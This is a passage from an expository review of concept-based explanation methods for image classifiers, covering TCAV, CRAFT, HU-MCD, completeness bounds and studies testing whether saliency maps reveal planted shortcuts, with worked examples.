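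The TCAV score often doesn't stabilise in the same way. For some images the sensitivity is almost exactly zero, so a tiny change in the vector can flip the sensitivity's sign. Averaging several runs helps, because the variance of the average over $s$ independent runs falls in proportion to $1/s$. Wenkmann and Garreau would therefore split 2,000 random pictures into, say, ten runs of 200 rather than use them all in one.

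More concept examples would help too. *FastCAV* (2025), which introduced a quicker way to compute the vectors, recommends at least 60 per concept. ACE keeps at most 40 pieces per cluster, and Kim and colleagues sometimes used 30 pictures. Neither recommendation removes the dependence Ramaswamy and colleagues found on the image collection, because a larger sample from Pascal would still contain only Pascal images.

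### Measuring how much a concept matters

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, replaced the share of positive signs with an estimate of how much a concept contributes. They average the concept vector over all positions in the layer, which leaves one weight $p_i$ for each channel $i$ and removes the dependence on where the examples showed the concept. Applying these weights to an image's feature maps gives a map $M$ of where the network detects the concept. The concept's attribution is then

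$$a = \sum_{u,v} M_{u,v} \sum_i p_i\, \mathrm{IG}_{i,u,v},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_{i,u,v}$ is the Integrated Gradients score of channel $i$ at row $u$ and column $v$ for the class (the method rescales all three quantities and drops negative values). Averaging $a$ over, for example, 200 images gives a summary of the class.

To compare this with TCAV, De Santis and colleagues trained networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. In all but one training set, 25 to 100 per cent of the pictures had a coloured tag with a letter, placed at random, and each class had its own tag. They tested the networks on pictures with the wrong tags. Accuracy on these pictures fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, which the networks mistook for taxis because of the taxi tag.

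TCAV gave high scores to both the tags and the objects in every network trained with tags, even though their real influence clearly differed. The new attributions followed the accuracy much more closely. They were close to zero for the zebra tag in the network trained only on tagged pictures, which had learned to predict "zebra" whenever neither of the other two tags was present.

This result weakens the claim that jerseys matter more than the ball, because ACE ranked them by the same kind of score that failed to rank tags and objects here. Ghorbani and colleagues note that ACE would work with another score, so the ranking could be repeated with attributions. But concepts such as "wheel" and "car" overlap, so their attributions would not add up to the class score and couldn't be used to measure how much of a prediction the listed concepts leave unexplained.

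## A lemon and an astronaut: concepts obtained by factoring activations

ACE puts each piece of a photograph into a single cluster. A piece that shows a jersey in front of a basketball court therefore counts as either "jersey" or "court", although the network may respond to both. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) instead describes the activations of each piece as a sum of several concepts. Like ACE, it finds recurring parts without anyone naming them first.

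### From crops to concepts

CRAFT starts with the images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not. The images for "shovel" can therefore include pictures without a shovel, so the concepts can reflect the network's mistakes as well as its successes. CRAFT cuts random crops from these images and enlarges them to the network's input size. The crops avoid the grey filling that ACE's irregular pieces need, and that Fel and colleagues consider a source of bias. Many modern networks are also trained on crops, so these inputs resemble their training data.

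At a chosen layer, the network produces a list of $p$ numbers for each crop. In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each channel over all positions, which removes the location of a feature within the crop. The lists for $n$ crops form a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2.$$

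The formula minimises the sum of squared differences between the real activations and the approximation. Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, a pattern of activations that recurs across crops. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments.

In an invented example, a layer has three channels and the method finds two directions, (1, 0, 2) for dirt and (0, 3, 1) for ski pants:

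| Crop | Activations | Amount of dirt | Amount of ski pants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 4) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 1 |

Crop 3's activations are the sum of the two directions, whereas ACE would have to assign the crop to a single cluster. The third channel responds to both concepts, so treating each channel as one concept, as Concept Relevance Propagation does, would mix the two.

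No amount can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another and never cancel. This tends to produce parts that people recognise. People still have to name each concept, which they do by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

The result depends on which crops the program takes. Without crop 1, the original pair of directions would fit the remaining two crops perfectly, but so would (0, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 3). Someone looking at the
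 second pair might name the concepts "ski pants" and "ski pants on dirt". Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF can have several solutions, although they found little variation between runs.

### Splitting mixed concepts

The last layers of a network tend to merge everything that belongs to a class, so a concept found there may be a mixture that nobody can name. CRAFT then takes the 10 per cent of crops where that concept is strongest and factors their activations at an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, which is the "recursive" part of CRAFT's full name, Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization.

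To test whether sub-concepts are easier to recognise, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops and asked which one didn't belong. Machine-learning experts were right 70 per cent of the time for concepts and 75 per cent for sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.18). For other participants, the figures were 61 and 67 per cent (P = 0.043). With 36 experts and 37 others, the study offers only modest evidence that splitting concepts helps.

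### Varying the amount of a concept

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and passes them through the rest of the network. Let $M_i$ be the multiplier for concept $i$, $M_{\sim i}$ the multipliers for all other concepts, and $Y$ the resulting class score. The importance of the concept is its total Sobol index:

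$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator is how much the score still varies, on average, when only concept $i$ changes.

Suppose the "shovel" score in the invented example is the first channel plus the third. One unit of dirt then adds 3 to the score and one unit of ski pants adds 1, so for crop 3 the score is $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$. Each multiplier has a variance of 1/12, so dirt contributes 9/12 to the variance of $Y$ and ski pants contribute 1/12. Their indices are therefore 0.9 and 0.1.

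Dirt has three times the effect of ski pants but nine times the importance, because variance grows with the square of the effect. Squaring also removes the direction of the effect, so if ski pants lowered the score by 1 instead of raising it, their index would still be 0.1.

The index has the advantage of including interactions. If the score were the product $M_1 M_2$, so that neither concept raised the score without the other, each would have an index of 4/7.

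Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol ranking with one based on TCAV by removing concepts from the activations, starting with the most important. Across more than 100,000 images, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking. Unlike TCAV, which measures only the effect of an infinitesimal step, CRAFT makes large changes to the activations and recomputes the output, so it comes closer to measuring reliance. But the changes are made inside the network, possibly producing activations that no real photograph would.

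CRAFT also gives some support to the finding that the eyes ranked first for Chihuahuas. For English springers, a breed of spaniel, Fel and colleagues describe the leading concepts as eyes, nose and fluffy ears, the same three parts that ranked highest in the SAT. CRAFT used no part masks, so this result can't be explained by differences in how often a segmentation model detects each part. However, it is only one illustrated example from one other breed.

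### An astronaut labelled "shovel"

Fel and colleagues' main example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet labelled "shovel". The standard ImageNet list has no class for astronauts, so the network had no correct label for the person, but that doesn't explain why it chose "shovel".

Fel and colleagues first made an ordinary heatmap with RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records the effect on the output. The heatmap gives each pixel one score for its influence on "shovel", so it can show that an area mattered but not what the network recognised there. If the astronaut's legs were bright, for example, the network might have been responding to their shape, the fabric or something that resembled a tool. They conclude that the heatmap fails to explain the mistake.

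CRAFT produces a separate heatmap for each concept and shows crops from other images that contain a lot of it. To make each heatmap, it applies an ordinary saliency method to the amount of the concept instead of the class score. This requires the derivative of that amount with respect to the activations. The amount is the solution of an optimisation problem, so CRAFT obtains the derivative from the conditions that the solution must satisfy.

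The two most influential concepts for the astronaut were dirt and ski pants. Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people often wear ski pants to clear snow from a driveway. The network's training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers, so it may have treated them as ski pants, the most similar thing in those images.

This explanation is much more specific than a heatmap, but part of it comes from the people who named the concepts. The direction called "ski pants" may respond to any thick, padded cloth. In that case, the network correctly detected padded cloth and didn't mistake a spacesuit for ski clothing.

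Editing the photograph would test the explanation. One could replace the lunar soil with a plain floor and the suit's trousers with jeans, first separately and then together. If none of these edits changed the label, the network was probably using something else, such as an object in the astronaut's hand.

### Predicting what the network will do

Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants saw images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then guessed its predictions for new images. These are their average accuracies over three sessions:

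| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 61.6% | 82.5% | 71.0% | 94.5% |
| Kinds of leaf | 75.2% | 82.6% | 78.6% | 86.1% |
| Red fox or kit fox | 59.9% | 53.7% | 47.0% | 52.2% |

CRAFT helped most when the network had a bias that people could discover. Even without heatmaps for individual images, its concepts raised accuracy on the first task to 84.8 per cent. For leaves, it was only slightly better than the best heatmap method, SmoothGrad, which reached 85.0 per cent.

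On the fox task, which tested whether people could understand complicated errors, CRAFT's users did worse than people given no explanation. None of the other methods beat that baseline either. So a convincing account of one error, such as the astronaut's, doesn't mean the method will help people anticipate others.

### Prevalence and reliability

A concept's importance score for a whole class may not apply to a particular image, especially one the network misclassifies. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) therefore compute each concept's importance for every image and then summarise the results with two measures.

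Let $\varphi_i(x)$ be the importance of concept $i$ in image $x$, and let $X_i$ be the set of images in which concept $i$ is the most important one. For a class with $N$ images,

$$\text{prevalence}_i = \frac{|X_i|}{N}, \qquad \text{reliability}_i = \frac{\text{correctly classified images in } X_i}{|X_i|}.$$

For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90 per cent of the images. The other concepts were the shape of a lemon wedge, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round, yellow objects. When the pile was the most important concept, the network classified only 40 per cent of the images correctly.

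That 40 per cent may be based on very few images, because the pile, the wedge and the green objects together accounted for only the remaining 10 per cent of the class. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, and in a set of that size the three concepts would share five. The pile also has little effect on the class as a whole. If it led in 3 per cent of the images, its errors would lower accuracy on lemons by only 1.8 percentage points.

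Prevalence counts only the images in which a concept ranks first. A concept that came a close second in every image would have a prevalence of zero, although it might matter a great deal throughout the class. The average importance of each concept would reveal such a concept.

Reliability also doesn't show that a concept causes errors. Photographs of piles of lemons may be hard to classify because each one is small or other fruit is mixed in. The network might do no better on them if it relied on another concept.

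To display the whole class, Fel, Boutin and colleagues plot each image as a point, placing images with similar concept importance close together. SpRAy grouped heatmaps in a similar way, but compared them pixel by pixel. In the newer plots, two images of lemons can be close together even if the lemons are on opposite sides of the frame. For "espresso", the plot has groups for coffee in a cup, foam, latte art, transparent cups and cup handles. The handle may be a shortcut, since many other drinks come in cups with handles.

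### An orange labelled "lemon"

The same summary can help explain why the network misclassified other things as lemons. In one photograph, it labelled an orange "lemon" because of the texture of the peel, which the two fruits share. Peel texture was also the leading concept for 90 per cent of real lemons, so the network relied on the same feature it usually uses to recognise them. It also labelled a cathedral roof "lemon" because of a wedge shape like that of a lemon slice.

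A heatmap of the orange would probably highlight the fruit, which would seem sensible for a fruit classifier. The class summary also shows that the network usually recognises lemons by a feature that isn't specific to them. This is a reason to check other citrus fruits, whereas the roof is a reason to check other wedge-shaped objects.

Reliability measures accuracy only on photographs of lemons, so a concept can be highly reliable and still make the network label oranges as lemons. To detect such errors, an analyst would also need to know how often the network is right when it predicts "lemon" mainly because of the peel.

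The explanation is also incomplete, because peel texture probably raises the score for "orange" too. Suppose that texture adds 5 to "lemon" and 6 to "orange", while colour adds 3 to "lemon" and 1 to "orange". The totals are 8 and 7, so the network predicts "lemon". Texture contributes most to the lemon score, but "lemon" scores higher than "orange" because of colour. Explaining the difference between the two scores would show this, and changing the colour or texture in the photograph would test it.

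### How much the concepts leave out

Fel, Boutin and colleagues show that ACE and CRAFT solve versions of the same problem. Both approximate activations by combining a small set of directions. ACE's k-means clustering allows only one direction per piece, while CRAFT's NMF allows any non-negative mixture. Principal component analysis (PCA), a third option, also allows negative amounts but requires the directions to be at right angles.

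They compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for a ResNet50, with lower values being better:

| Method | Reconstruction error, relative to the activations | Change in concepts between sets of images |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 |

For the last column, they extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched them and measured how far the directions differed. NMF was much more stable than PCA and almost as accurate. This tests only whether different photographs of a class give the same concepts, not whether the concepts found in one photograph stay the same after a small change to it.

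The reconstruction errors are large, so a summary based on NMF concepts may describe the network well only if the missing part of the activations has little effect on the network's predictions.

The same paper proves that four methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, rank concepts in the best possible order for removing them one by one at the last layer before the class scores. The rest of the network is linear there, so each concept contributes separately to the score. CRAFT's Sobol index isn't among the four. A concept that lowers the score by 3 has a higher index than one that raises it by 1, but removing the first would raise the score. Fel, Boutin and colleagues combined NMF with Integrated Gradients for the rest of the paper, including the lemon example.

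### Accounting for the whole score

A concept list is complete if it is enough to recover the network's output. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, a method that also accounts for whatever the concepts leave out. It takes 400 images per class, divides them into segments with the original Segment Anything Model, and clusters the segments by their activations.

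To avoid ACE's grey filling, HU-MCD passes both the segment and its mask through the network and ignores activations that come only from hidden areas. Each concept is then a set of several directions rather than one, so it can include some variation in how a wheel or an ear looks. A remainder contains everything outside all the concepts. At the last layer, the activations $a$ and the class score are

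$$a = a_1 + \dots + a_k + a_{\text{rest}}, \qquad w \cdot a = w \cdot a_1 + \dots + w \cdot a_k + w \cdot a_{\text{rest}},$$

where $w$ holds the network's weights for the class (the formula leaves out a constant). If a "police van" score of 12 consisted of 5 for wheels, 3 for the logo and 4 for the remainder, a third of the score would have no named explanation.

The relation guarantees that the sum is complete, but it would also hold for meaningless concepts. It also requires a layer followed only by linear operations. Grobrügge and colleagues suggest extending the scores to earlier layers by approximating the rest of the network with a linear model.

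They ran a study with 41 participants and ten ImageNet classes to test whether people understood the concepts. Participants saw a highlighted part of an image and had to choose the matching concept from five groups of examples. The table below includes MCD, the earlier method that HU-MCD builds on.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts that participants found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
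| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% |

Random guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time, and the study excluded people who scored below that. The study didn't include CRAFT, so it doesn't show which of the two newer methods is easier to understand.

In a separate test on 500 images, masking the parts that HU-MCD ranked highest reduced accuracy faster than masking those ranked highest by ACE or MCD. Masking changes the network's input, so this test is better evidence of what the network relies on than the sum of contributions is.

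HU-MCD also found human hands among the concepts for "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. Hands are a plausible shortcut that a list of frog parts would not include. One could test whether the network relies on hands by removing them from frog photographs or adding them to pictures of other small animals.

The segmentation step still limits what the method can find. It keeps only masks that cover at least 1 per cent of the image, or about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. A dog's eye of 100 pixels or a small watermark would not become its own segment.

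### Bounds on the missing part

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, September 2026) extended the analysis to methods that reconstruct the activations only approximately. It divides such a method into an encoder, which turns activations into amounts of concepts, and a decoder, which turns the amounts back into activations. CRAFT's decoder, for example, multiplies each direction by its amount and adds the results.

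The reconstruction error $\mathrm{RE}$ is the typical difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The fidelity error $\mathrm{FE}$ is the typical difference between the network's outputs for the two. The completeness error $\mathrm{MCE}$ is the smallest error that any formula could achieve in predicting the network's output from the concepts alone. Kůr and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{MCE} \le \mathrm{FE} \le L \cdot \mathrm{RE},$$

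where $L$ is a limit on how much the rest of the network can magnify a change in activations. For a class score at the last layer, $L$ is the length of the weight vector. The "shovel" score in the invented example has weights (1, 0, 1), so $L = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If the reconstruction error were 0.5, the typical error in the score could be at most 0.71.

When the decoder and the last step are both linear, the concepts' contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the class score for the rebuilt activations. This sum then differs from the network's original score only by the fidelity error. The same generally isn't true of probabilities, because the softmax isn't linear.

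Kůr and colleagues checked the bounds on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. At the last layer, the fidelity error was only about a quarter of its upper limit, because most of the reconstruction error was in directions that hardly affect the output. This suggests that the large errors in the earlier comparison may matter less than they seem. With a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the contributions was hundreds of times too high to be useful.

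These errors are averages over a set of images, so they can hide a rare shortcut. Suppose the concepts omit a watermark that adds 2 to the score in 3 per cent of photographs, and the reconstruction is otherwise perfect. The overall fidelity error is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 2^2}$, or about 0.35, although the explanation is wrong by 2 in every watermarked photograph. Listing the images with the largest errors would be a good way to find such cases.

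The framework also covers FACE, a 2025 concept extraction method with its own guaranteed bound on how far predictions based on its concepts can differ from the network's. Like the bounds above, this bound concerns agreement between outputs and doesn't show that people will name the concepts correctly.

Kůr and colleagues have the same reservation about their own results, and cite evidence from sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that describe activations using a few concepts from a large set. On SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders in language models, better scores on standard technical measures didn't necessarily mean the autoencoders were more useful for interpretation. Image classifiers may differ, but this result is a reason to test concepts with people or edited images as well as measure reconstruction.

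### Concepts that are enough, and concepts that are necessary

Importance scores don't show which combinations of concepts are enough for a prediction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) searches for these combinations. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the method erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both sets are minimal, meaning that leaving out any concept would stop the set from having this effect.

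Unlike CoF tables, this method can detect when a network relies on interchangeable parts. If a network can recognise climbing from either rock or a helmet, "rock" and "helmet" would each be an abductive explanation, and the two together would be a contrastive explanation.

The method takes its concepts from a list of 150 to 300 words instead of discovering them by factoring activations. It gets a direction for each word from CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space, and uses a linear map to connect that space to the classifier's activations. The concepts need no masks or example pictures, but the method can only use a concept such as "watermark" if someone has put it on the list.

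To prove that one concept out of 300 is enough, the program would have to test it with every possible selection of the other 299, which is impossible. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original answer. Each check then needs only one run of the last part of the network. They report evidence for this assumption, but it may fail for concepts that count against the class. The guarantee also depends on erasing a concept without changing the others, and they note that erasure can change them.

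They tested five networks on ordinary photographs and satellite images. In one example, the concept "harbour" was enough for a network to predict "ship", and in another, "forest" was enough for "deer". Both examples suggest the background alone could produce the answer. But the program erased concepts from the activations, so testing whether the network relies on the harbour would still require replacing it in the photographs.

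A single image can have thousands of these explanations. For correctly classified cars, one version of the search found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image. For lakes that another network mistook for pasture, it found more than 10,000 abductive explanations. Canizales and colleagues therefore count how often each explanation occurs across a group of images, much as a CoF table counts edits. They report that a few short explanations cover a large majority of the images.

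## Dog classifiers with known defects: do explanations reveal them?

A part-by-part summary inherits the errors of the saliency maps or concept scores behind it. Researchers can look for these errors by deliberately giving a classifier a defect and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Hinns and Martens did this with watermarks, but they knew what to look for. Two studies led by Julius Adebayo also showed defective dog classifiers to other people and asked whether they would recommend the classifiers.

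### Every dog in a bamboo forest

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, after pasting every bird onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they tested it on backgrounds without animals, it classified sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97 per cent of the time, so it could produce these labels from the background alone. A dog against the sky would have been a stricter test, because the animal and the background would have supported different labels.

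Adebayo and colleagues made saliency maps with 15 methods and compared each map with an ideal one, which had all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. In a second comparison, they weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background. All 15 methods then scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and they concluded that the maps do reveal this defect.

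The second comparison is easy to pass because it mostly checks that the background gets similar scores with and without an animal in front of it. A method that always highlights bamboo because the stems have many edges would pass. Maps from a network that ignored the background would show how much of the similarity comes from the picture itself.

The study with people used a ResNet-50 that distinguished ten breeds, including Chihuahuas. In the defective version, each breed had its own background in the training photographs, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and a canyon for beagles. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent had experience with machine learning. They played testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. After seeing photographs, predicted breeds and saliency maps, they rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely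 not) to 5 (definitely). These are the mean ratings, with medians in brackets:

| Saliency method | Normal network | Network that learned the backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.88 (4) | 2.35 (2) |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 (4) | 1.98 (2) |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 (3) | 3.05 (3) |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, participants rated the defective network more than one and a half points lower than the normal one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher. Most participants said the defective network's maps didn't highlight what they had expected, yet some recommended the network anyway.

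They were much firmer in rejecting a network trained on random labels, with medians of 1 or 2. But they did so because it named the wrong breeds, and they paid little attention to the maps. A network that has learned the backgrounds names most breeds correctly as long as the backgrounds stay the same, so only the maps could reveal the defect. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may rely less on predicted labels when the subject is less familiar to them than dogs.

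### A tag that the user may not know about

In the 2020 study, the defect was easy to see because the background filled most of every picture. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user doesn't know which feature to suspect. They added one of three shortcuts to the images of a single class: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The classifiers sorted hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photos of the same ten dog breeds.

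They first confirmed that each defective network relied on its shortcut. For a tag linked to class $j$, they took pictures that the network did not assign to $j$, added the tag and counted how many switched to $j$:

$$\text{score} = P\big(\text{prediction with tag} = j \,\big|\, \text{prediction without tag} \neq j\big).$$

A network counted as defective if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. Because the score comes from an editing test, there is little doubt about what the defective networks relied on.

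The table shows the average SSIM for the dog classifiers with the tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged pictures: defective network's map and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
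| Tagged pictures: normal network's map and the same ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Clean pictures: defective network's map and normal network's map | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The first row shows that a user who already suspects the shortcut, and looks at tagged pictures, will see the tag highlighted. The second row makes this much less informative, because the tag is highlighted almost as much for a normal network that ignores it. With plain gradients, the normal network's maps were even closer to the ideal map of the tag. The difference was clearer on hand X-rays (0.67 against 0.46 for Integrated Gradients), so the problem depends on the pictures. Clark and colleagues found a similar effect in 2026 with their logo on cats and dogs.

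The third row simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only clean pictures. For three of the four methods, the similarity is around 0.4, which counts as weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps do change when a network has learned the tag. But a map of a clean picture can't highlight a tag that isn't there, and a user can't tell from an unfamiliar map what is wrong. Two normal networks started from different random weights might also differ this much, and Adebayo and colleagues don't give a figure for that.

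*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing this ability across all types of explanation. However, a person might not notice a difference that the score detects.

Knowing about the shortcut didn't help when the shortcut was a blurred background. On pictures with the blur, the defective dog classifiers' maps had a similarity of only 0.29 to 0.35 with the ideal map.

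### Concept scores without the right concept

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, mainly on networks that predict a child's stage of development from the bones of the hand. A radiologist had marked the wrist, the finger joints and other regions as concepts. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes to these concepts, TCAV showed that the network used them. It also raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. But TCAV also failed to detect blur, even when blur was one of the concepts.

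When the list contained only anatomical concepts, the scores for the defective and normal networks did not differ significantly. This doesn't prove the scores were the same, but it is consistent with the SATs for zebras, which looked much alike without the watermark row. A user who sees sensible scores for the wrist and the finger joints can't conclude that the network uses nothing else.

ACE doesn't need the list, but its first step has to isolate the shortcut as a separate segment. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms of the kind ACE uses. The tag became a separate segment in only 25 per cent of the pictures, and segmentation was ineffective for stripes and blur. Prompted models such as DINO-X do much better with small marks, but only when someone prompts for those marks.

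The third type of explanation ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. In the 2020 study, 91 per cent of the most influential training pictures for a test picture with a planted background had one too. This could be a strong hint, because a person may notice what the top pictures have in common. But it works only if the test picture contains the shortcut.

### What 200 people recommended

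Two hundred people then rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, warning |
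|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected the defective network, and they did so only when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods are effective for people when the shortcut is unknown, and that only TCAV is effective when the shortcut is known and visible.

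A milder reading of the results is that SmoothGrad maps and TCAV scores did make people less confident in the defective network. People who saw either one gave it a 3 even without a warning, while people who saw no explanation gave it a 4, the same as the normal network. The influential training pictures didn't help people tell the networks apart, since every median was 3. A rating of 3 is a poor basis for rejecting a classifier, but it might be a good enough reason to test it further, which the study didn't let anyone do.

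### Maps that survive random weights

One reason a map may highlight an unused tag is that some methods take much of their pattern from the picture rather than from the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already shown this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They erased what an Inception v3 network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that explains the network should change completely when this is done.

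Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the classifier's weights were randomised, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. The maps from these last two methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without any training.

After several blocks of layers had random weights, the Integrated Gradients map still showed a recognisable bird, and the order of the pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The picture largely determined where the strong scores were, and the network determined their signs. A SAT of an untrained network could therefore still rank the eyes above the body, because scores with random signs cancel less in small parts.

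In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This training taught the network nothing general about digits, but its Integrated Gradients maps still traced the digit's shape. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for real explanations.

The 2020 study repeated the weight test on VGG16 with ImageNet weights, the type of network used for the Chihuahua ranking. Deep Taylor maps hardly changed when the higher layers had random weights. Those layers turn visual features into classes, so a Deep Taylor map of a Chihuahua may show where VGG16 detects detail rather than why it classifies the image as a Chihuahua. But the eyes also ranked first with plain gradients, which pass the test, so the ranking doesn't depend on Deep Taylor alone.

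*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test itself, finding that the result depends on the pictures used. When pictures contained more than one object but only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed the test. But in an ordinary photograph with one large object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight much the same thing.

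Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is accurate. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that don't modify the gradients are sensitive to random weights. It suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. If so, a map could change simply because it became noisier.

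In 2025, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied the weight-randomisation test to its own modified transformer, and the maps changed greatly when the weights were random. This rules out the edge-detector problem for that design, but doesn't show that the maps rank parts correctly.

### What averaging cannot remove

Suppose a method scores part $k$ in photograph $j$ as

$$s_{kj} = t_k + b_k + \varepsilon_{kj},$$

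where $t_k$ is the part's true influence, $b_k$ is a bias that affects this part in every photograph, and $\varepsilon_{kj}$ is random noise. The average over $n$ photographs approaches $t_k + b_k$. The spread of the noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the bias stays the same size.

In an invented example, a breed's ears have a true influence of 0.4 on the classifier and its eyes 0.2. The method adds 0.3 to the eyes every time because they are dark, shiny and sharply outlined. Its scores also have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the eyes score 0.5 and the ears 0.4, so the method ranks them in the wrong order.

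| Photographs averaged | Chance that the eyes come out ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% |

More photographs therefore make the wrong answer look more certain, and a significance test would support that answer. Nobody has shown that eyes rank first for Chihuahuas because of a bias towards high-contrast parts. But averaging over 100 photographs can't rule this out, and neither can agreement between several methods if they share the bias.

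As a control, one could compute the same table, with the same photographs and masks, for a network with random weights. If the eyes ranked first there too, we would learn little from their rank about how the trained network recognises Chihuahuas. Because random weights also change the noise, a better control might be a network trained on another task, such as telling indoor photographs from outdoor ones.

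### Birds with removable parts

The most direct check compares a method's scores with the effect of removing each part. This is difficult with photographs, because a dog without eyes looks unlike anything in the training data. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using computer-generated birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and a program can redraw the same scene with any one of them removed.

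Each species combines one of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The 50 species were chosen at random from the 2,592 possible combinations. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. Some training images show birds with missing parts, so a network has seen such birds before. When a part is missing, every species that matches the remaining parts counts as correct.

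To test a method, they add up its attributions within each part and compare the order of the parts with the order of the actual drops in the class score. For one invented bird:

| Part | Drop in score when removed | True rank | Rank by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wings | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Tail | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Eyes | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Feet | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

The rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{5 \times 24} = 0.4$, where 12 is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Hesse and colleagues average $\rho$ over all test images and rescale it as $(1+\rho)/2$, a measure they call correctness. This bird alone would give a score of 0.7, and ranking the parts at random would give about 0.5.

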